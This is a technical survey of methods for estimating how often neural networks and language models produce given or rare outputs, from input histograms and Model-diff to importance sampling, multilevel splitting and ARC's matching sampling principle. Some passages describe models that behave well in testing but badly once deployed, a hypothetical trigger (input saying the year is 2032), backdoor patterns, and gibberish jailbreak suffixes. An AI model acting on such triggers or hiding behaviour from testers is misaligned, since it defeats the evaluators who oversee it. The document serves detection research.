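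The same thing happens with images. The classifier that counts white pixels takes images of 4 pixels. Suppose a file format stores each pixel as two bits and displays 00 as black and the other three codes as white. There are still 16 possible pictures, but 256 possible files.

| White pixels | Share of the 16 pictures | Share of the 256 files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 4.7% |
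| 2 | 37.5% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 42.2% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 31.6% |

The classifier gives every picture the same output as before, but the share of inputs that it calls bright rises from 31% to 74%.

The result can depend on the encoding even if duplicate files are counted only once. Camera sensors measure light on a linear scale, while ordinary image files store roughly the 2.2th root of the amount of light, which leaves more of the 256 levels for dark shades. If all levels are equally likely, the average pixel has 50% of the maximum light in the linear encoding and 31% in the root encoding. The average over a whole image of 784 pixels is rarely more than three percentage points from these values. A classifier that accepts images with more than 40% of the maximum light would accept nearly all images in the linear encoding and almost none in the root encoding.

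Resolution can have an even larger effect. Suppose an app shrinks 12-megapixel greyscale photographs to 28 by 28 pixels by averaging, then passes them to a digit classifier. Each pixel in the shrunken image is the average of about 15,300 original pixels, which reduces the standard deviation of static from 73.9 grey levels to 0.6. Nearly every possible photograph therefore reaches the classifier as an almost even grey square. The histogram over photographs is a narrow spike near the logit for that square, whereas the histogram over 28 by 28 images peaks at the logit for static.

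Bit depth matters less, as long as the levels stay evenly spaced. Going from 256 to 65,536 grey levels adds 4,347 to the entropy of nearly every bin but hardly changes each bin's share. Using only black and white does change the images, because static then has much stronger contrast.

For text, input length matters most. The language model BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so among all sequences of up to 66 tokens, those with exactly 66 outnumber all the shorter ones by about 30,500 to 1. A histogram for "up to 66 tokens" is therefore in practice a histogram for 66.

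Liu and colleagues count the arrays of numbers that the network can receive, which gives one definite histogram per network. But the shares in that histogram depend on the input format, which is a design decision often made for convenience. Two language models with different vocabularies, for example, have different input spaces.

### What other distributions give up

Let μ(x) be the probability of input x under some other input distribution. The share of the bin at z is then

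p_μ(z) = Σ μ(x), summed over the inputs in the bin = ρ(z) × (the average of μ in the bin)

The uniform histogram's representative inputs can't give a usable estimate of this average, because realistic inputs account for nearly all of μ but are far too rare within a bin to appear in a sample. If they make up e^−500 of the bin, the estimated average will be practically zero. A new input distribution therefore requires a new run of the sampler rather than a conversion of the uniform histogram.

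One option is to let a generative model supply the distribution, as Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, did for image classifiers. Their generator g turns a short list of random numbers, h, into a realistic image. To find images for which the classifier has a chosen confidence t, such as 50%, they run Markov chain Monte Carlo over h with the weight

w(h) = p(h) × exp(−(f(g(h)) − t)² / (2σ²))

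Here p(h) is the probability of h under the generator, and f is the classifier's confidence. The second factor allows small misses because few images, if any, have exactly the target confidence, and a walk would never find them. Booth and colleagues used σ = 0.05, so an image that misses the target by 0.05 keeps 61% of its weight, and one that misses by 0.2 keeps 0.03%.

Bayes-TrEx finds realistic images that test sets lack. The classifier gave two digits 40% to 60% confidence each on only 12 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Those 12 images covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, while Bayes-TrEx found examples for 38. Booth and colleagues also tested a network that answers questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple solid objects. They wrote the distribution over these scenes by hand. In one sampled scene of cubes and cylinders, the network was 97.1% confident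 that there was a sphere. Removing one small red cylinder cut its confidence to 0.1%.

However, how often the classifier was undecided depended on which generator produced the images, even when the generators were trained on the same digits. Booth and colleagues used two standard kinds of generator, variational autoencoders (VAEs), which tend to produce blurry images, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce sharper ones. They found many ambiguous digits with a VAE but hardly any with a GAN. To check whether the sampler was missing ambiguous GAN images, they trained a second classifier to be undecided between each digit and the next. With this classifier, the same sampler and GAN produced ambiguous images for all ten pairs. They concluded that the original classifier is rarely undecided about sharp digits.

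Bayes-TrEx also misses inputs that the generator can't produce or almost never produces, including static and most backdoor patterns. It can show what an ambiguous digit looks like, but it doesn't estimate what share of digits are ambiguous. Booth and colleagues add that it works only with generators that take a fairly short list of random numbers.

A second option is to write the distribution down. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use eight token distributions, each of which draws the tokens independently. One draws pieces of hexadecimal code, another draws English words according to their frequency, and a third fills the blanks in a fixed template. The probability of an input is simply the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

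μ(x) = μ₁(x₁) × μ₂(x₂) × … × μₙ(xₙ)

Anyone can sample exactly from such a distribution and reproduce the result. But words drawn independently don't form sentences, so the inputs are unrealistic. Wu and Hilton list this as one of the two main limitations of their work and suggest using a generative model's output instead.

Wu and Hilton also describe a use for a deliberately broad input distribution. A model might behave well in tests and badly once people rely on it. To detect this, testers could craft a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. The uniform distribution is wide enough, but it gives any particular sequence of 25 GPT-2 tokens a probability of only about 10^−118. If a language model gives the tokens in that sequence an average log-probability of −3, it gives the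 whole sequence a probability of e^−75, or about 10^−33. A catastrophe that only fluent instructions can trigger would be far easier to detect under the language model's distribution. Wu and Hilton note that, with either distribution, the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't trigger it by accident.

### The retreat to likely texts

For language models, Liu and colleagues chose a third option and counted only texts to which the tested model assigns high probability. When they introduced *Model-diff* in December 2024, they wrote that the space of all token sequences is "not ideal", because most of its members are random tokens and an analyst learns little from them. This is a considerable retreat from their first paper, which treated coverage of the entire input space as the method's main advantage.

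They measure likelihood by the negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over the n tokens of a text:

z = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | the tokens before it)

A z of 3 means the model gives a typical token of the text a probability of about e^−3, or 5%. Liu and colleagues pick a range of z in which the samples look readable and weight all texts in that range equally. The 2024 version of OmniInput does the same for texts of 25 or 100 tokens.

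The range has to exclude the lowest values because the texts there are mostly repeated words. One of GPT-2's 25-token samples with an NLL near 1.5 is mostly a repeated list of grocery stores and restaurants. Repetition lowers the average NLL because a phrase that has already occurred several times is easy to predict. If the first 4 tokens of a text have an NLL of 8 each and the other 21 have an NLL of 0.5 each, the average is 1.7, lower than for an ordinary sentence whose tokens have NLLs of 3 or 4. Samples with an NLL near 5.5 are mostly hard to understand.

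The definition of z also limits how much of the input space such a range can cover. A text of n tokens with an NLL of z has probability e^(−nz) under the model, and probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most e^(nz) texts can have an NLL of z or less. For 25 tokens and a range that ends at 4, that is e^100 texts, or about e^107 if the average leaves out the first token, as it does in many programs. There are about e^271 possible sequences of 25 GPT-2 tokens, so in either case the range covers less than e^−163 of them.

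Equal weighting has the same effect within the range as before, on a smaller scale. A walk at temperature T settles where entropy rises by 1/T per unit of z, and the hottest walks on these texts had a temperature of 0.056. If the walks together covered the range, entropy rises by about 18 or more per unit throughout, and each bin of width 0.1 holds at least six times as many texts as the bin below. At least five-sixths of all texts with z between 2 and 4 would then lie above 3.9. Liu and colleagues set the upper limit by looking at samples, and this choice therefore largely determines which texts they compare.

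Restricting the inputs to a range of likely texts also excludes some that matter for safety. Automated attacks on chatbots often add gibberish-looking strings to a request, and these strings have a high NLL.

### OmniInput on GPT-2 and Llama

Liu and colleagues first checked the language version of OmniInput on a space of 10^8 inputs, small enough to enumerate. They then applied it to two sizes of GPT-2 and to the first two generations of Meta's Llama models. People scored whether samples from each bin made sense, and these scores gave precision-recall curves, as in the previous section.

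At 100 tokens, GPT-2 medium did better than the smaller GPT-2, but both had low precision. The samples tended to repeat phrases, such as "put clean clothes put things wash clothes", and generally weren't fluent. At 25 tokens, the first Llama did better than Llama 2, with higher precision at a similar recall. Llama 2 scores higher on standard benchmarks, so this test doesn't measure general ability.

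Liu and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at producing the next token may not fully match the NLL it gives to a whole sentence. Equal weighting is probably part of the explanation. When a model writes text normally, a text appears with probability e^(−nz), so the share of its output in the bin at z is

ρ(z) e^(−nz)

The total probability that the model gives to texts at a given z is largest where entropy rises by n per unit of z, where n is the number of tokens. For 100 tokens, the slope there is 100. At higher values of z the slope is lower, and weighting all texts equally favours those that the model could write but seldom does. Precision in that range describes how the model scores unusual texts, which a chatbot's users would rarely see.

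Some of the readable GPT-2 samples contained email addresses, or company names with street addresses. Liu and colleagues say these might be leaked training data. But when they searched online, the companies and addresses didn't seem to match, which suggests the text was more likely made up.

### A sentiment classifier and its keywords

The 2024 version also covers DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Liu and colleagues trained it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 91% accuracy. They then sampled texts of 66 tokens, the maximum length in the dataset, and 10 tokens, the typical length.

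The texts with a logit of 7, which is strongly positive, are strings of unrelated words that include some praise. One short text begins "brave searing vivid" and continues with "uploaded" and "loyalists". Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on positive keywords rather than sentence grammar or structure.

The samples show that keywords alone are enough to get a high logit. They are weaker evidence that the classifier ignores grammar in real sentences. Suppose a few words of praise can produce a logit of 7 and leave 60 tokens free. Each free token adds ln 30,522, or 10.3, to the entropy. If the text has to be a plausible sentence, with an NLL of about 4 per token, each adds only about 4. Word salad then outnumbers sentences by about e^380, so it would fill the bin even if the classifier handled every real sentence perfectly. One could test for grammar by comparing the logits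 of "a dazzling film" and "by no means a dazzling film".

The published samples also suggest that the walk was moving slowly. All five of the 66-token texts have "dazzling textual" as their second and third words, and four of them begin with "positive". The short samples, which have the same logit, do not share an opening like this. The walk therefore probably produced some of the long texts by modifying others, so the five together provide little more information about the bin than one would.

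### Scoring one model's texts with another

Model-diff compares two language models by running each on the other's likely texts, so it doesn't need human scores. It samples the texts using parallel tempering with reweighting, so they appear as often as they would in a uniform draw from each model's range of likely texts.

The results fall into four groups, according to which model supplied a text and whether the other model assigns it a lower or higher probability. The example in *Model-diff* has 5 texts in A's range and 6 in B's, with 4 in both. Model B assigns a lower probability than A does to 3 of A's texts and a higher probability to 2. Model A assigns a higher probability than B does to 3 of B's texts and a lower probability to 3. The true ratio of the four groups is therefore 3:2:3:3.

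Now suppose that we can only sample, and that we draw 100 times from A's texts and 300 times from B's. The draws from A split 60 to 40, and 80 of them are shared texts. The draws from B split 150 to 150, and 200 of them are shared. As with recall in the previous section, dividing by the counts of shared texts puts both samples on one scale:

60/80 : 40/80 : 150/200 : 150/200 = 0.75 : 0.5 : 0.75 : 0.75 = 3 : 2 : 3 : 3

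Liu and colleagues ran four comparisons. In the table, the first group is set to 1.

| Models A and B | Tokens | A's texts, less likely to B | A's texts, more likely to B | B's texts, more likely to A | B's texts, less likely to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and large toy models | 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
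| Llama and Llama 2 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

The toy models write eight digits with a sum divisible by 30. Enumerating all 10^8 strings gives ratios of 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73, so the sampled ratios are off by at most about 4%. When each model's groups are added up, the small model has 35% more strings in the range than the large one by sampling, and 33% more by enumeration. This agreement confirms the arithmetic of the method, but a space of 10^8 strings is no harder to explore than the toy images were.

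With real models, nearly all texts fall into the two groups where the second model gives them a lower probability. The probable reason is that a text can enter a model's range because that model overestimates its probability, and a different model doesn't make the same errors.

Because the middle groups are almost empty, the ratio of 29.84 means that GPT-2 medium places about 30 times as many 100-token texts in the range from 4 to 5 as GPT-2 small does. This large ratio may come from a small difference between the models. A factor of 30 is 3.4 units of entropy. If entropy rises by 20 per unit of NLL, as it does where the hottest walk settles, shifting one model's curve by 0.17 NLL would produce the whole factor. With a steeper curve, a smaller shift would be enough.

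The figure also depends on a small number of shared texts. Every text sampled from either model had an NLL at least about 0.25 higher under the other model. A shared text must have an NLL between 4 and 5 under both models, so the model it was sampled from must give it an NLL below about 4.75, but most texts are close to 5. Any error in counting these rare shared texts multiplies the final ratio. Three runs gave a standard deviation of 3.14, but all three could share the same error.

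People can still score the texts to judge which model's outputs are more reasonable. Liu and colleagues did this for the two GPT-2 models at 25 tokens, using texts on which the models differed by 0.6 to 1. Precision was nearly the same, at 0.56 for small and 0.58 for medium. Recall, on a relative scale, was 0.32 for small and 0.57 for medium, so they prefer medium.

### Detecting a noisy copy

Liu and colleagues propose using Model-diff to find plagiarised models. They copied GPT-2 small and added random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The copy assigned the original's texts lower probabilities than the original did, as a different model would. But the original assigned nearly all of the copy's texts higher probabilities than the copy did. No pair of real models showed this pattern. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 gave the same result, with more overlap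 between the two histograms.

The pattern makes sense because noise raises the NLL of most texts and the copy keeps the original's quirks. As a plagiarism test, Model-diff has been tried on only one base model and one kind of disguise, and a thief is more likely to continue training a stolen model than to add noise to it. The gradient-based samplers also need access to a model's weights, and anyone who has both sets of weights can find the noise more easily by subtracting one from the other. Model-diff would be more useful against a thief who had also rearranged the hidden units, since that changes the order of the weights but not the outputs.

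### Newer language models

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and both Llama models from 2023, so these comparisons describe models several generations old. The version of OmniInput that Liu and colleagues published in 2025 adds OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. No comparable study of a leading model from 2026 seems to exist. One reason must be that companies seldom release the weights of their best models, and the samplers need those weights to compute gradients.

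Recent work on newer models mostly fixes the input and samples the outputs. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes giving a model the same prompt many times and counting the answers, grouping those that are worded differently but equivalent. This needs no access to the weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the prompt fixed and looks for unusual completions. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) does change the input, but only from one version to another, to test whether the distribution of answers shifts.

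These studies face a similar counting problem, because the number of possible responses also grows exponentially with length. But a model assigns every response a probability, so researchers don't need to choose an input distribution for the responses. They still need to choose a distribution over prompts to measure how the model behaves across them. One attempt to do without meaningful prompts, *The Randomness Floor* (2026), reports that seven language models never gave all tokens equal probability, even when the input had no meaning. It measures how uneven those probabilities are, but doesn't count the inputs that lead to them.

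## Estimating how often one rare output occurs

Many safety questions concern only one kind of output, such as a collision-avoidance network steering towards another aircraft. Answering them requires one tail of the output distribution and none of the rest. Given an input distribution μ and a condition on the output, the task is to find

P = Σ μ(x), summed over every input x whose output meets the condition

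If μ is uniform and the condition is that the logit is at least λ, P is the share of inputs in the bins from λ upwards. If the condition is that a model with many classes picks class t, the bins measure t's margin over the other classes, and P is the share of inputs in the bins from 0 upwards. Random sampling needs about 1/P draws to find one example. When P is too small to measure this way, Wu and Hilton call the task low probability estimation.

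### Why one tail can matter more

A rare output can still occur often if a model is heavily used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

A rare output can also become common when the inputs change. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until its input indicates that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but some detail, such as the name of the president, would probably show that they were fake. Hilton suggests filling in the doubtful details at random, so that a few of the articles happen to be convincing. If an article has eight such details and each random choice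 is convincing one time in ten, one article in 100 million triggers the behaviour. A good estimator would reveal the danger without anyone writing a convincing article.

Estimating the probability of a bad output requires someone to specify that output in advance. A person looking through the images from Liu and colleagues' sampler could notice the black backgrounds without having planned to look for them, but a single probability can't reveal unexpected patterns like this. It is also a poor measure of safety against an attacker, who needs only one bad input.

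### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, brought a method called adaptive multilevel splitting to neural networks. Kahn and Harris had described the basic idea in 1951, for particles passing through a material. Let s(x) be a score that reaches 0 when the rare output occurs, and choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. Then

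P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

Each factor is the share of inputs above one level that are also above the next. Nine factors of 0.1 multiply to 10^−9, and a few thousand samples are enough to measure each one.

In the 100-pixel counter, for example, the fraction of images with at least 80 white pixels is about 5.6 × 10^−10. With levels at 57, 62, 66, 69, 72, 74, 76, 78 and 80 white pixels, each level keeps between 7% and 13% of the images that reached the previous one (or of all images, for the first level), and the nine shares multiply to that fraction.

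The program finds the levels as it goes.

1. Draw N inputs from μ and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a tenth of the inputs lie at or above it, or at 0 if that is lower. Record the share that survives.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small Metropolis steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. This makes the copies different from one another.
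5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

With N = 10,000, each share of 0.1 has a relative error of about 3%. If the errors are independent, the product of nine such shares has a relative error of about 9%. With 1,000 steps per copy, the whole calculation takes about 80 million runs of the network. Random sampling would need about 120 billion runs for the same accuracy.

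A run also produces part of the histogram, since the product of the first k shares is the share of inputs with scores of at least L_k. Each level lowers the entropy by 2.3 units, so a drop of 2,000 units, like the one reported for the small MNIST network, would take about 870 levels. As with the Wang-Landau algorithm, the difficulty is that small steps have to connect the inputs at each level. A Wang-Landau walk keeps returning to common outputs, so it can reach a rare bin by a new route. A splitting population never goes back, so if all the copies descend from one kind of image, they may never find other kinds.

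Webb and colleagues tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and the other 328 couldn't. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, typically in about three seconds each. Ten billion random draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest violations. When no violation exists, the level never reaches 0, so the program stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

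In an experiment on image classifiers, μ was uniform over images that differed from one test image by at most ε in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment tracked an MNIST network through training designed to make it resist changes of up to 0.1. Failures became rarer for ε = 0.2 as well, but for ε = 0.3 they started becoming more common after about 20 rounds of training. The estimated failure probabilities went down to e^−250, far below the e^−61 that random draws could reach in the age of the universe.

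### Adding gradients

The Metropolis steps in this version make random changes without using gradients, much like the steps that kept the plain Wang-Landau walk among inputs that look like static. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turned splitting into a hypothesis test of whether the probability of failure is below a critical level, with guarantees for a finite number of samples. Two years later they added gradients to the method.

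Gradients don't fit the original method, because with a uniform μ every input above the level has the same weight, and a constant weight has no slope. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, replace the sharp cut-off with the weight

w(x) = μ(x) e^(−βV(x))

where V is how far the score falls short of 0, and is 0 for inputs that produce the rare output. At β = 0 all inputs keep their original probability. As β grows, the weight concentrates on the rare inputs. The shares in the product become averages of e^(−(β′ − β)V), where β′ is the next value of β. These are essentially the weights of parallel tempering, with β in place of 1/T, so gradient-guided walks can sample from them.

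On a linear model with a known failure probability of 10^−12, the gradient versions were clearly more accurate for the same amount of computation. On MNIST with ε = 0.15, Webb and colleagues' version needed at least 500 moves per level to reach the average estimate that the gradient version reached with 10, although one gradient move can involve several runs of the network. With fewer moves, Webb and colleagues' version gave estimates that were far too low. On a ResNet-18 trained on photographs, it returned zero at every setting tried. This failure is dangerous because a zero can be mistaken for evidence that the network is very robust.

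### Rare tokens in small language models

Text makes the problem harder because tokens can't change by small amounts. Wu and Hilton tested four methods on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token from a vocabulary of 48,262. The models always output the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the input.

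To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight token distributions. For each distribution, they picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They allowed each method about 2^16 (65,536) model runs. A set of that many random inputs would produce a token of probability 10^−5 at least once about half the time, but only about one such set in 15,000 would produce a token of probability 10^−9.

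Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then correct for the change:

P = average over q of μ(x) / q(x) for inputs that produce the output, and 0 for the rest

Suppose a model outputs the target exactly when the input starts with a word of probability 10^−6. If q uses that word half the time, half the draws are hits, each with a weight of 10^−6 / 0.5. The average over all draws is 10^−6, which is the target's true probability.

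The simpler method, which I'll call token reweighting, still draws each token independently but raises the probability of tokens that, according to the gradient, tend to increase the target's score. It can't account for combinations of tokens, such as when the target scores highly only if the last two tokens match. The other method, an input walk, handles combinations by giving each whole input the weight μ(x) e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's score. It samples inputs in proportion to this weight, using a Metropolis walk that proposes changes based on the gradient.

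The remaining two methods use activation extrapolation, which works without finding any input that produces the output. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, record its internal activations or scores, and extrapolate to the tail. A basic version fits a bell curve to the margin and calculates how much of the curve lies above 0.

The more ambitious version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final vector of 512 activations into two parts, a and b. Part a lies along one direction that matters a lot for the target, and b is the rest. The method combines every a with every b, including parts from different inputs, so 65,536 samples give 4.3 billion combinations. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

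Suppose the target wins only when a and b are both in their top thousandth. If the parts are independent, P is 10^−6, and the 65,536 samples will probably include no such case. But they will include about 65 high values of a and 65 of b, so pairing every a with every b gives about 4,300 winning combinations out of 4.3 billion, or 10^−6. The method fails if the parts depend on each other. P is 10^−3 if high values of a and b always occur together and zero if they never do, but the estimate is still 10^−6 in both cases.

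Wu and Hilton choose a and b to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. More samples improved the results only up to a point, which they attribute to the false assumption that a and b are independent.

### Scoring the estimates

An ordinary squared error would be useless here, since it hardly distinguishes an estimate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate Q:

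loss = P/Q − ln(P/Q) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the importance sampling methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each method's estimate Q with aQ^c + b, fitting a, b and c to the true probabilities of the other tokens in the same test. The table gives the average losses after this adjustment.

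| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token reweighting | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Input walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was more accurate on average, and the input walk had the advantage in the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. The accuracy is still modest, since the input walk's loss of 1.48 is close to that of an estimate 11 times too high or about four times too low. The loss also varied widely between input distributions. In the four-layer model, the input walk had a loss of 0.55 on the fill-in-the-blanks template but 2.19 on Spanish tokens, where quadratic logit decomposition did better with 1.77.

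The adjustment is a bigger problem because it requires true probabilities for similar tokens, which nobody would have in a real application, and because the constant b hides every estimate of zero.

### Splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without the adjustment and added a new method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's final activations instead of its input tokens. Activations are continuous, so small steps and gradients work well.

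The method samples activations from a distribution. To build it, Parulekar and Liu rescale the activations and model each coordinate as an independent Student-t variable, which takes extreme values more often than a normal variable does. The method scores each point by the target's margin and moves 2,000 points through successively higher score levels.

They also replaced the loss. For a true probability P and an estimate Q, theirs is

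loss = P^(α−2) × ∫ (t − P) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = P to t = Q

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when Q is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises overestimates relative to underestimates. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura-Saito loss, and α = 1.5 gives a loss of 2.96 both for an estimate ten times too high and for one ten times too low. Larger values of α penalise underestimates more.

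| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Token reweighting | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Input walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Activation splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

The methods that won the 2024 test come last here because their estimates of zero are now penalized. How far they trail the other methods depends on ε. With the ε used for α = 1.5, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 when the true probability is 10^−9 and about 3,400 when it is 10^−5. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the published code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its estimates.

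The best method depends on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while activation splitting is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real one, and would prefer quadratic logit decomposition. Activation splitting might suit someone with limited time to investigate alarms, though it takes 300 to 400 times as long per token.

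None of the unadjusted estimates is accurate enough to rely on. Guessing 10^−7 for every token would be wrong by at most a factor of 100. The penalty at α = 1.5 would then be at most 16.2, which is lower than every average in the α = 1.5 column. The guess works only because the test tokens' probabilities are all known to lie between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and it doesn't distinguish rare tokens from common ones. A useful method should still beat this baseline, which Parulekar and Liu don't include.

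Part of the measured error comes from the reference probabilities. A token with a probability of 10^−9 appears only about four times in 2^32 samples, so its reference probability is uncertain by nearly half. This uncertainty is too small to explain errors of a factor of 100 or more. Repeated runs of activation splitting on the same token gave nearly the same estimate, so the errors are mostly systematic, and agreement between runs doesn't show that an estimate is accurate.

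The assumed distribution of activations seems to be a major cause of underestimates. On 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, activation splitting gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low. When Parulekar and Liu replaced the Student-t distribution with a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were that low. A version that allowed several coordinates to be extreme together gave no estimates that low, although 12 tokens are too few to be conclusive.

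### When searching fails and when extrapolating fails

A hit from importance sampling proves that the output can occur, because it comes with an input that anyone can check. Finding no hits proves very little, since both importance sampling and splitting could miss a case like the hidden trigger of 16 exact pixel values from an earlier section, where the score gives no guidance until all 16 match.

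Even when q finds some triggering inputs, the estimate can be wrong. Bai and colleagues warn that this can happen when a rare output comes from several separate regions of the input space. Suppose there are two such regions, each with a probability of 10^−9, and q almost never samples one of them. Nearly every run will then give an estimate of about 10^−9, half the true value, and the runs will agree with one another. Very occasionally, a run will sample the neglected region and give an enormous overestimate. These overestimates make the average over all runs correct, but they don't help someone who does only one run. To cover every region, Bai and colleagues find the most probable point of each by exact optimisation and build q around these points. Their guarantees cover piecewise-linear networks whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians.

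For some functions, an output's probability is easy to estimate even though nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton mention SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Treating the bits as independent and fair gives a sensible estimate of 2^−256 for any chosen output. Such cases are the best argument for extrapolation, although its results so far have been worse.

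Extrapolation can make the opposite error, assigning a positive probability to an output that no input produces, because the combined or simulated activations may not correspond to any text. The standard version of activation splitting also assumes that the coordinates are independent. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this and recommend checking the estimates against real inputs.

The two approaches also lead to different ways of making a model safer. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, the established practice of finding bad inputs and training on them. Training it to lower an extrapolated estimate could, in principle, remove a behaviour that no one has managed to trigger. Hilton and his colleagues have since studied simpler networks and estimates made without running the model.

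### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Some recent studies keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often a model's random choices of words lead to a harmful response. This is a tail of a different distribution, but the methods are related. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, drawing responses from a second model that produces harmful ones more often. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability as a product of conditional probabilities, as in splitting, for models whose internals are hidden.

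The program by Liu, Didier and colleagues starts many responses at once, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then gives each group the same number of continuations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished texts look risky. The program copies them until there are 500, and cuts the other 990 down to 500. The risky group keeps its total weight of 1%, so each of its texts now counts for 0.00002 instead of 0.001. The estimate is right on average for any choice of groups, but the extra copies are wasted if the groups have little to do with the final outcome.

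## Estimating outputs from the weights without running the model

A network's weights fully determine its output for every input, so in principle one could calculate its average output from the weights without running the network. Wilson Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, compare this to solving an integral. One could estimate the average of x² for x between 0 and 1 by squaring a million random numbers in that range and averaging the results, which typically gives an answer within about 0.0003 of the truth. Calculus gives the exact answer, 1/3. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues do something similar for a simple kind of network, using a good approximation instead of an exact formula.

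The share of inputs in one bin of an output histogram is also the average of a function that is 1 when the logit falls in the bin and 0 otherwise. The probability of a rare output is the same kind of average.

Knowing how a model works can greatly reduce the computation needed to estimate such an average. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each has a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure makes them independent. The probability of the catastrophe is then their product, 10^−18. Random sampling would need about 10^18 draws to find one case, but a few million draws are enough to roughly estimate each condition's probability. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives this example and proposes a general principle about such shortcuts.

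### The matching sampling principle

Let M_θ be a network with weights θ that takes n-bit inputs and returns a real number. The goal is to estimate its average output over all 2^n inputs. Averaging the outputs on 1/ε² uniformly random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so ε = 0.01 takes 10,000 runs.

The matching sampling principle conjectures that a calculation based on the network's structure can always do at least as well. In its first version, it states that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε:

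1. G takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − average of M_θ)² ≤ ε² × variance of M_θ.
3. G is "mechanistic".

The third condition has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of estimating an average score over all numbers up to 2^30, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 100 numbers are checked, and 60 score +1 and 40 score −1, their total is 20. A sampler divides this total by 100 and estimates 0.2. A mechanistic estimator assumes by default that the two scores balance, so it counts the unchecked numbers as adding nothing and divides by 2^30, which gives about 0.00000002.

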